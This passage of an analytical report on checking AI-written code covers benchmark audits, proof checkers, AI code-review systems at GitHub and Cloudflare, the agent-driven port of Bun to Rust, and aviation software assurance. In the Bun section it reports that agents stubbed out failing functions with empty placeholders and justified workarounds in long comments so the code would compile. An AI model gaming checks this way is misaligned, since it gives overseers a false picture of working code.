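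OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 selected problems is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

Some models solved problems whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a required name from the project's release notes, so passing the test partly reflected its memory of the project.

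OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The main problem was tests weak enough to let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents. Human-made tests can therefore cause false accepts as well as false rejects.

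These rates don't carry over directly to a team's own tests. Developers had written most of the tests behind the rates to check one particular change, and they knew what names it used. The tests became unfair when applied to solutions from agents that had seen only a short description. A company would create the same problem by giving its agents a vague request and an old set of tests.

Given the audits, some of the gain that Tao and colleagues report from official tests may come from learning unstated requirements. When an official test fails because a function is missing, the error message can reveal the name the test requires.

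Running code can also help find bad tests. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, describes having coding agents attempt each task and studying which tests they failed. It says this can expose faults in the tests and specifications that are hard to find by reading.

### How a proof checker works

A machine-checked proof covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test. For example, a program might take two numbers, a and b, and return a if a ≥ b, and b otherwise. Its specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least b by assumption and meets the other two conditions because it equals a. If a < b, the result is b, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped.

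A proof checker is a program that accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Proofs about programs with loops are longer, and usually show that some statement is true before the loop starts and that each pass keeps it true.

A proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or an agent wrote the proof. It may reject many correct programs because the agent hasn't found valid proofs for them. It accepts a program that violates the specification only if the checker has a fault or the proof rests on a false assumption, for example about how other software behaves.

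An agent can fail thousands of times against a sound proof checker without getting a wrong program through, so repeated attempts are much safer than with a reviewing agent. GPT-6 Astra accepted about 40% of the wrong code it reviewed in BOBA-Bench. If its verdicts on successive wrong versions were independent, it would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of accepting at least one of five.

The specification can still be too weak. Lahiri discusses one that an empty list always satisfies. A specification for finding the larger of two numbers, a and b, is also too weak if it requires the result to be at least as large as both but not to equal one of them. A program could then return the sum of their absolute values, and the checker would accept a valid proof that it meets its specification.

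### Formal methods applied to agents' work

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a small banking simulation whose AI-written code nobody inspects. An AI system first looks for ambiguities in the specification, and a person resolves them. The method then requires a proof that no transfer creates or destroys money, a check of the same property while the program runs, and precise contracts for each operation, written in Z, a mathematical notation for specifications.

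The proof covers the operations as the specification defines them, so the run-time check is needed to connect it to the generated code. A program that sent every payment to the wrong account would pass this check because the total would stay the same, so the contracts have to rule that error out. The case study also departed from its method by adding the Z contracts after the code was written. It shows how a team might arrange such checks, but one simulation can't show how often they would fail.

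Sistla and colleagues used formal tools to check agents' explanations of code. An agent answers a question in prose, and a model translates the answer's claims into formal statements. A logic program then checks whether the answer follows from those statements.

In a simple example, a program must never print a number other than zero, but it sets d to 2 and prints d. If the agent reports both facts correctly, the logic program detects the violation. But if the agent reports that d is zero, the logic program finds nothing wrong, because it relies on the agent's claims. Sistla and colleagues left checking those claims against the code for future work. Their method can therefore catch faulty reasoning but not a consistent argument based on a misreading of the code.

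The researchers tried the method on 20 cases in which a program used a variable before giving it a value, and the formal tools validated the agent's explanation in 13. In another 20 cases, they asked the agent whether two pieces of code did the same thing, and the tools caught six of its eight wrong judgements. This is promising, because another model might well have accepted those mistakes. But the samples are small, and the researchers assumed that the user had already stated the property to verify.

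### When the specification is wrong

If 3 in 100 specifications ask for the wrong thing, a pipeline that proves every program meets its specification will still deliver about 3 wrong programs in 100. A specification can also leave a question open, as the launch-interceptor specification did about how to measure an angle. Zietsman argues that no verification pipeline can catch a wrong specification, because such pipelines only check whether the code conforms to it. He recommends testing with users and watching how they use the software.

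That goes slightly too far, because a reviewing model may know something that the specification writer didn't. Suppose the person who wrote the aviation scenarios had swapped the two fuel reserves. The tests would then require the wrong values, and a proof would confirm that the program used them. Gemini recognised the correct rule in all five of its reviews, so it might have objected to the specification. Claude had defended the same swapped values, so it would probably have approved it. A person would still have to look up the rule to decide which model was right.

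## What deployed review systems report

A company that uses agents to review its own software doesn't have the hidden tests that let researchers tell which programs in an experiment are wrong. It has to judge its reviewers by measures such as whether developers act on the comments, how often they undo a change, and how the reviewers do on a collection of known bugs. Most of the published figures come from companies that built or sell the reviewer.

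### GitHub's three tiers

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, sells an AI reviewer for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* describes the version announced around the start of December 2026, in which several reviewers examine the same change independently and the system combines their findings. In *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, the Korean reporter 송 (2026) names the models in the two cheaper tiers.

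| Tier | Reviewers | Filter | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median cost of a review | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, all GPT-5.6 Luna | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | |
| Balanced | Three, all GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra checks the findings | 61% | $1.18 | $0.25 |
| Max | Eight, from three models | Another agent checks the findings | 67% | $7.90 | $1.12 |

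The last column compares each tier with the one above it. Balanced costs 99 cents more than Lite and catches 4 percentage points more of the issues, while Max costs $6.72 more than Balanced and catches another 6. Assuming an average of one real issue per change, each extra issue would cost about $25 to catch when moving from Lite to Balanced, and about $112 when moving from Balanced to Max. That may be a good price for catching a bug that would have taken a service offline, but Max still misses a third of the issues at about 42 times the cost of Lite.

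These prices are rough because they treat median costs as averages and because GitHub tested the tiers on different work. The Lite and Balanced experiments covered 1.4 million pull requests, including ones from outside the company, while the Max test used 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. The models, number of reviewers and filter also all differ between tiers, so the table can't show which of these produced the improvement.

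GitHub explains the design with the formula for independent reviewers, by which three reviewers that each catch 60% of bugs catch 94% together. According to 송, GitHub acknowledges that repeating the same reviewer helps less after the third run because each model rarely catches certain bugs. Eight independent reviewers would each need to catch only 13% of issues to reach the 67% reported for Max. These models almost certainly do better than that individually, so either their findings overlap heavily or the filter discards many real issues.

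To reduce the overlap, GitHub tried mixing GPT-6.1 Sol with Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, its own collection of real changes with known bugs. With a budget of $3 per review, the best setup that used both models caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup that used only one. Using both therefore cut the share missed by about one eighth. This modest gain is in line with the trials in which a second model found somewhat more than a repeat review did. Part of it could be luck. GitHub points out that the mixed options include the single-model ones, so the best of them can never score lower. The top score from a longer list is also more likely to be high by chance, and ReviewBench has only 219 changes.

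### How a real finding can disappear

More reviewers produce more false alarms, so each tier filters the findings before developers see them. Lite groups reports of the same issue and publishes the issue only if enough reviewers reported it.

송 repeats an example from GitHub, in which three reviewers checked a change to a program that keeps product data in a cache. All three noticed that the code gave the expiry time in seconds, although the cache uses milliseconds. Two noticed that the cache would keep old data after somebody renamed a product. One warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled that case. If a finding needs only one vote, the developer sees both real bugs and the false warning. If it needs two, the developer sees only the real bugs, and if it needs three, the developer sees only the expiry bug.

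The only finding with a single vote in this example was false, but such a finding could also be a real bug that the other reviewers missed. Suppose that each of four reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a bug. At least one will notice it 76% of the time, but two or more will do so only 35% of the time. A two-vote rule would therefore discard the bug in more than half of the cases where someone found it. If each reviewer had an 80% chance, the rule would lose the bug less than 3% of the time. The real bugs that voting removes are therefore mostly the hard-to-notice ones, which extra reviewers are supposed to catch.

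A vote also can't remove a false alarm that comes from a shared misconception. All of Lite's reviewers use the same model, so they may well make the same false claim.

Balanced and Max use another agent instead of a vote. It examines each finding and can open files outside the proposed change. In the cache example, it could find the code that handles missing products, drop the false warning and keep both real bugs. It could also keep a real bug that only one reviewer reported. GitHub says this produced better findings in its experiments, and 75% of the comments from Balanced pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three tiers. But a single agent can now mistakenly delete a finding that every reviewer agreed on.

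Checking findings can take longer than producing them. Help Net Security mentions a study in which the security company Forescout analyzed networking software. About 80 hours of validation followed about 10 hours of automated analysis, and the researchers confirmed 99 of the 312 candidate flaws they examined.

### What ReviewBench counts as a bug

GitHub published its benchmark in October 2026 in the post *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), the benchmark's 219 pull requests come from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages, with fewer very small changes than GitHub normally receives. To build the answer key, GitHub gathered possible issues from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each issue against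 the same criteria.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of these known issues that it finds. A bug that none of the sources noticed isn't in the key, so missing it doesn't lower a reviewer's catch rate. Such bugs are probably harder to find than average, and if so, the true catch rates are lower than the published ones. AI models helped compile the key, so it may also contain a disproportionate number of bugs that AI models find easily. ReviewBench's second set of scores credits valid findings outside the key, but an AI judge decides which of those are valid.

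A model's score can change a lot depending on the list of issues it is graded against. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and counted how many of the human reviewers' issues they found. Given only the changed lines, the models found between 15% and 31%. This doesn't contradict GitHub's figures, because the models were older and had less to read than GitHub's reviewers. But people also raise issues that models tend not to.

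Results also depend on who runs the test. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* describes a test in which the company Greptile reported that its own tool caught 82% of bugs. The tool caught 45% when a competitor, Augment Code, ran an evaluation on the same five projects. Greptile's test had only 50 data points, but the gap is still too large to be due to chance alone. DeepSource also sells code review, so it has its own reasons to doubt its rivals' numbers.

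In a test with users, which GitHub treats as its final measure, it replaced the single reviewer in Lite with several independent runs combined into one review. The share of comments that led developers to change the code was 8% higher than with the single reviewer, the catch rate was 13.6% higher, and the cost per review was 8% lower. This is some of the best evidence that several cheap reviewers can do better than one, because it comes from real work with a control group. But an AI model decided which comments had led to changes, and GitHub estimated the catch rate from how much further review people still had to do. If developers read less carefully once agents have commented, they will find less, and the agents will appear to have caught more. Both groups had an AI reviewer, so this problem probably affects the comparison less than it would affect an absolute catch rate.

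### Specialised reviewers at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, gives each of its AI reviewers a different job. Its paper *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) says the company first tried several existing AI review tools. Many worked well, but they weren't flexible enough for a company of its size. It then tried sending the changed lines to a model and asking it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended adding error handling to functions that already had it.

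In Cloudflare's current system, a coordinator agent launches up to seven reviewers, each in its own session. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and the company's internal engineering rules, and they can search the rest of the code. The coordinator merges duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is and posts a single comment. The system approves changes it considers clean and blocks those with serious problems. Cloudflare has run it on tens of thousands of changes and says it flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy". Accuracy matters because developers soon ignore a reviewer that is often wrong, but it doesn't measure how many bugs are in the changes the system approves.

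Cloudflare's seven specialists each look for a different kind of problem, so if the security reviewer misses a security hole, the documentation and performance reviewers are unlikely to report it. GitHub's reviewers all examine the same change, so they duplicate more of one another's work but have more chances to catch a hard bug. Cloudflare's arrangement makes more sense as a way to stop one reviewer with a long list of duties from neglecting some of them.

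Some failures of a review system are unrelated to its judgement. Early on, a small percentage of Cloudflare's review jobs hit an error because the description of a very large change exceeded an operating system limit. Cloudflare worked around the limit, but the error shows that an automatic reviewer can fail to start on the largest changes, which probably need review most.

### Porting Bun to Rust

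Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so this is again an operator's account. It is unusually useful because it describes which check was used at each stage.

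The original had 535,496 lines of code. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it would fail, and a fixer applied their suggestions.

| Stage | Work by agents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Translating 1,448 files | Writer, two reviewers and fixer | None |
| Making the code compile | The same | The Rust compiler |
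| Making each command start | The same | Running the command |
| Passing the tests | The same | Bun's existing test suite |
| After the merge | Eleven rounds of security review | Fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs |

Two reviewers examined every line in the first stage, but none of the code worked at the end of it. This counts less against the reviewers because their task was to compare each new file with the original and with a translation guide, and Sumner had forbidden the agents to run the compiler, which would have been too slow with dozens of them working at once. When the agents sorted out the dependencies between parts of the program, they uncovered about 16,000 compiler errors by Sumner's count. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the number at about 1,600.

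When told to make the code compile, the agents also replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders instead of fixing them, and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. The loop of writers and reviewers was repeating this error when Sumner noticed it and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. A few hours after this human correction, the problem had stopped.

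The existing tests provided most of the assurance. They contain more than a million assertions (individual checks of the program's behaviour). The Bun team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions, and a misreading of the Zig code during the translation could not have affected them. On the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed. One fault can make many files fail, and the servers may have caused some failures, but the number is still striking because agents had already reviewed the code several times. Two days later, the number of failing files was down to 23. Sumner merged the Rust version after every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, with none deleted or skipped, and after he had checked by hand that the tests were really running.

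Later checks still found defects. The team followed up on findings from the security reviews and set up continuous fuzzing of the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. Some of those bugs may have come from the old program, since a faithful translation copies its mistakes.

Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June. The developer Willison (2026) found traces of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, and quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on Linux. This confirms that many people have used the new version, so a serious and common fault would probably have come to light, though rare faults might not have.

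The port is a good example of agents producing working software remarkably quickly, but it is also close to a best case for outside checks. The old program was a complete reference, and years of work had gone into the tests before the first agent started. A team that asks agents to build something new has no such reference or tests to start from.

### Output doubled and reverts stayed flat

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of a similar shift at a mid-sized software company that had no such reference program. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per engineer had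 nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Human reviewers didn't keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months, automated reviewers reviewed more changes than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging.

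The rate of bad changes stayed flat while the number of changes doubled, so more bad changes in total reached the shared code. The flat rate is still encouraging for anyone who feared that quality would collapse, especially since the new changes were larger on average and so had more room for errors. But the study can't show that the automated reviewers kept the rate flat, because it had no comparable group of AI-written changes that went without them. The writing agents may simply have made few obvious mistakes. He and colleagues designed their comparison to measure the effect of AI on output, not the effect of AI review on defects, and they regard the company as an unusually favourable place to use AI. Most of the increase in output came in newer parts of the code, with hardly any in the oldest.

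Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a set of Anthropic agents that review pull requests, fix problems and approve the kinds of change a team's policy allows. Anthropic reports that on the team that makes Claude Code, where automated review is part of a broader process, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The company's models and habits presumably changed over the same months, so review may explain only part of the fall. Anthropic advises most customers to start by letting the approving agent observe, with no power over what they merge.

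Studies of public projects suggest that developers review some kinds of agents' work more than others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects rarely merge changes without any review. Among those that do, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers infer that teams focus on riskier changes. That is generally sensible, but skipping review of tests may be unwise because an agent's faulty test can let a faulty program pass, as the experiments on test writing showed.

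*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed. At any given moment, those written by bots were 21.5% less likely to be merged than pull requests without a Copilot review. Copilot's comments may have exposed faults that delayed them, or the bots' work may have been worse or less welcome to begin with. We also can't tell from a delay whether the merged version was correct.

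### The bugs that nobody finds

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, so the revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty and how many of those faults people discover. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, of which 40 are faulty, and its developers discover and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 2%. A year later it merges 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty, but its developers know the code less well and discover and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is still 2%, although the share of faulty changes has doubled from 4% to 8%. The study by He and colleagues doesn't show that this happened at their company, but the decline in human comments makes it harder to rule out.

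The number of comments that developers act on has a similar gap, because it leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed. It counts the bugs that the reviewer reports and any false findings that a developer or a fixing agent accepts.

Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. The study found that AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as code that engineers had written and their colleagues had reviewed. Some of these problems appear only under real traffic or when services interact, so a reviewer that reads a single change is unlikely to predict them. The two sets of code differed in both who wrote them and how they were reviewed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

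A company could estimate its undiscovered bugs by having people thoroughly test a random sample of the changes its agents approved. The sample would have to include changes that nobody had complained about, because the usual figures count those as correct. The estimate would still miss any bugs the testers overlooked, so it would be more reliable if they tested the code against the users' needs rather than the agents' account of what it does.

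## Independent verification in aviation

Aviation has decades of experience in checking software whose faults can kill people. For onboard software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it as one acceptable way to meet its rules in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A manufacturer that chooses it should satisfy every objective that applies to its software and show the FAA the evidence on request. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

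The number of objectives depends on the harm that a failure could cause. Engineers first assess the safety of the whole system, then give each piece of software a level from A to E. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, lists these counts:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
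| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that an objective requires independence if someone other than the author has to verify the work. Other published tables list slightly fewer of these objectives, with 30, 18, 5 and 2 for levels A to D. On either count, Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independence for 12 more. For the most dangerous software, the standard therefore mainly adds a second person to checks that Level B already requires.

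Software gets fewer checks if the safety assessment underestimates the harm it could do. The level is also a poor guide to how often the software will fail. Rapita Systems' table gives a maximum failure rate of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, but this is a target for the aircraft's systems, usually measured per flight hour. Satisfying all 71 objectives doesn't show whether the software meets that target, and Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could.

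### Tracing requirements and measuring tests

According to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, 43 of DO-178C's 71 objectives concern verification. Many of them depend on traceability, which means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Following these links in both directions can reveal requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and code that no requirement calls for.

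The team writes tests from the requirements, then measures how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result on its own.

Suppose an aircraft should raise panels on its wings after landing if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. A programmer mistakenly writes code that requires both. In one test, the panels are armed and all the wheels are on the ground, and the panels rise. In another, the panels are unarmed and all the wheels are in the air, and the panels stay down. Both tests pass, and they satisfy Level B because the decision has been both true and false. Level A also requires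 a test in which only the right-wheel condition changes. With the panels armed and only the left wheels on the ground, the code keeps the panels down when they should rise, so the test fails and exposes the mistake.

In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, models' tests ran nearly all the code but missed most of the faults, so high coverage was weak evidence of correctness. It is stronger evidence under DO-178C because the expected results come from written requirements and other people review the tests. But if the requirement itself had wrongly specified "both", incorrect code could have passed every test with full coverage.

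### People and tools that check

DO-178C requires only that the checker be a different person from the author. The two can work for the same company, use the same methods and have the same training, so they could share a misconception, as some of Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Engineers acting for the regulator also take part in four reviews at different stages of a project, according to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*. In the United States, some of these engineers are the manufacturer's own employees, whom the FAA has authorised to act on its behalf.

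A tool can also replace a human check, but the manufacturer may first have to show that the tool is fit for that use, a process called tool qualification. According to Rapita Systems, a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to meet an objective without verifying its output. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* describes the aim as assurance that the tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

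There are five qualification levels, of which the first is the strictest. The level depends on what a faulty tool could do:

| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It checks the software, and the team skips other work because of its result | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It checks the software and could only miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

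A program that generates code can put an error into the aircraft's software, so it has to meet a much higher standard than one that measures test coverage. For Level A or B software, the standard for a checking tool also rises one level if the team relies on the tool to justify skipping another check.

A tool is qualified only for specific purposes, and its qualification isn't permanent. Under the FAA guidance, the manufacturer has to analyse the effect of any change to the tool or the environment in which it runs. This rule would be awkward to apply to a reviewing agent whose model changes every few months.

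### Computers that differ on purpose

An identical spare computer protects an aircraft if the first one breaks, but not if the software they share has a mistake. Designers of some flight controls therefore make the computers differ, an approach called dissimilar redundancy. Military Embedded Systems gives the example of the space shuttle, where four of the five computers ran identical software and the fifth ran a different program in case a fault stopped the other four.

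The Boeing 777 has three digital primary flight computers, which calculate how the control surfaces should move. FlightGlobal describes four other units, mainly analogue, that read the pilots' controls and drive the surfaces. The three flight computers are alike, but each contains three lanes, and each lane has a different type of processor. A fault in one type of processor should therefore make one lane's output differ from that of the other two.

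It is less certain how much the software differs between the lanes. The engineer Garlington (1996) recalled in an online discussion that all three ran the same source code, translated by a different compiler for each processor. If he was right, the design guards against a faulty compiler but not against a mistake in the source code. He did not think this mattered much, because in his experience separately written programs gave little extra protection. As a simpler fallback, the 777's analogue units can pass the pilots' commands directly to the control surfaces if all the digital computers fail.

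The Airbus A320 has five flight control computers and four different software packages, according to Military Embedded Systems. The computers are of two types, with different makers and processors. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates how a control surface should move, and a monitor channel, which makes its own calculation. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The two channels run different programs, so the two types of computer need four packages.

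| System | What differs | What stays common |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle's four main computers | Only the physical machines | Software and requirements |
| Space shuttle's fifth computer | Software | Type of computer and the flight's requirements |
| Boeing 777's three lanes | Processor and compiler | Source code, if Garlington was right, and requirements |
| Airbus A320's two types of computer | Maker, processor and software | Rules for how the aircraft should respond to the pilot |

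Each A320 flight control computer has a command channel and a monitor channel. When the two disagree, the computer can't determine which is wrong, so it gives up control and another computer has to take over. If the rules for how the aircraft should respond are wrong, both channels can calculate the same wrong movement and never disagree. Airbus, like Boeing, has to check those rules by other means, such as simulators and test flights.

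### Looking for shared causes

Engineers often calculate an aircraft system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets a target of one failure in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also stops the other channel, both will fail together once in ten million hours, which is 100 times more often than the target allows.

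Common-mode analysis looks for shared causes of failure. Wherever the safety argument relies on two things not failing together, engineers check what the two share, including software, hardware, requirements, manufacturing, maintenance and input data. Related analyses consider equipment installed close together, and outside events, such as a fire or a burst engine, that could damage several systems at once. When engineers find a shared cause, they can remove it or show that it is sufficiently unlikely.

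The same mathematics describes Eckhardt and Lee's programs that fail on the same difficult inputs, but the engineers rarely know how difficulty varies, so the analysis depends on someone thinking of the right shared cause. For example, two channels may have separate power supplies, cables and rooms but run the same faulty program.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup.

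The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a limited range. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup could not take over because it had already shut down for the same reason.

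The calculation served no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off. It kept the unit aligned on the ground, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while in flight mode so that a team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

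The backup was only one of several layers that could have prevented the loss:

| Layer | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Backup unit | It ran the same software on the same movements |
| Analysis of risky conversions | It wrongly assumed that this number could not get too large |
| Tests of the unit alone | They did not include Ariane 5's path |
| Simulations of the whole flight | They used stand-in software instead of the real units |
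| Design reviews | They did not notice the faulty assumption or the missing test |

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. Their analysis found seven numbers whose conversion might fail, and they added protection for four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and thought those numbers were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this decision. Lions found no direct justification for it in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

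The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the unit's specification, so testers who worked from the specification had no reason to try it. The project originally planned to include the real units in its simulated flights, but changed the plan in 1992. Lions accepted the technical reasons for the change, but thought it risky to assume that tests of the unit alone, or its use on Ariane 4, had shown it was ready. A ground test with simulated signals for Ariane 5's path would have exposed the fault.

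Under the FAA's guidance for aircraft, a company that reuses old software has to examine the software's service history for safety problems. Ariane 4's good record would not have revealed the overflow that caused Ariane 5's failure, because Ariane 4's flights had not produced numbers large enough to trigger it.

The units also shut down because their designers had mistakenly focused on random hardware faults, after which it makes sense to stop a broken unit and switch to a healthy one. On flight 501, both units were healthy, and Lions suggested that they could have continued to provide their best estimates. The board recommended treating software as faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct.

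### The flight plan that stopped both systems

On 28 August 2023, the system that the company NATS runs to process flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped for several hours. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, commissioned an independent panel to write the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The regulator estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel puts the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million.

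A valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris triggered the failure. The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for a point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's filed plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The filed plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore produced a route that left the UK before entering it. It detected an error and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive false data.

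The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS says in its report that the backup applied the same logic and got the same result. As with Ariane, the backup was mainly meant to handle hardware failures.

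The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan and stopped again. NATS's engineers did not contact the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The supplier estimates that it then found a solution in less than 30 minutes. Meanwhile, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handled in a typical busy hour.

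Unlike Ariane's specification, NATS's design document covered the problem by requiring the software to handle duplicate codes. But the logic was more complex than the supplier expected, and its programmers missed the requirement. Neither the supplier's tests nor NATS's acceptance tests revealed the omission. Traceability is meant to catch this kind of gap by linking each requirement to code and a test.

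NATS and the supplier argued that they could not reasonably have foreseen such an unusual flight, since the system had processed more than 15 million plans without receiving one. If such a plan occurs once in 15 million, a test of a million random plans would have only about a 6% chance of including one. But the panel expected a test of the written requirement. That test would have had a better chance of triggering the failure, although it also depended on several other features of the route.

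NATS later discovered that the original 2018 software would have kept running. It also lacked the rule about duplicate codes, but it contained another check that would have flagged the route as nonsensical and sent the plan to a person. NATS had not known about this check. The supplier omitted the check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, and tests of the new version did not reveal the omission.

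The regulator could have audited both versions but chose not to, because it judged them unlikely to create significant safety risks. It audited 22 of the 88 changes that NATS reported in 2021. Its judgement about safety was reasonable, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. Stopping was a safe response for air traffic control, although it was fatal for a rocket in flight. But because the audit policy was based on safety, it gave little protection against severe disruption.

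A backup with different software might have helped, because the requirement was right and a second team working from the same document might have avoided the coding error. NATS uses different software in some of its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio, but says it is expensive to develop and check. The panel thought the system should at least have set aside the plan that stopped it. NATS replied that the software couldn't detect whether one plan or many were affected, and that losing a plan could be dangerous. The supplier still agreed, with hindsight, that the system should not have been designed to send the backup a plan that had already stopped the main system.

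### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) records that one MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and another shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

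In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) lists safety issues that include MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so the second couldn't reveal a false reading from the first. After the pilots countered an MCAS command, the system could reset and push the nose down again.

In its safety case, Boeing treated the pilots as another layer of protection and assumed that they would recognise an unwanted command and respond quickly enough. Indonesian investigators concluded that these assumptions had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Checking the code against its requirements would not have revealed this error, because MCAS did what its designers had specified.

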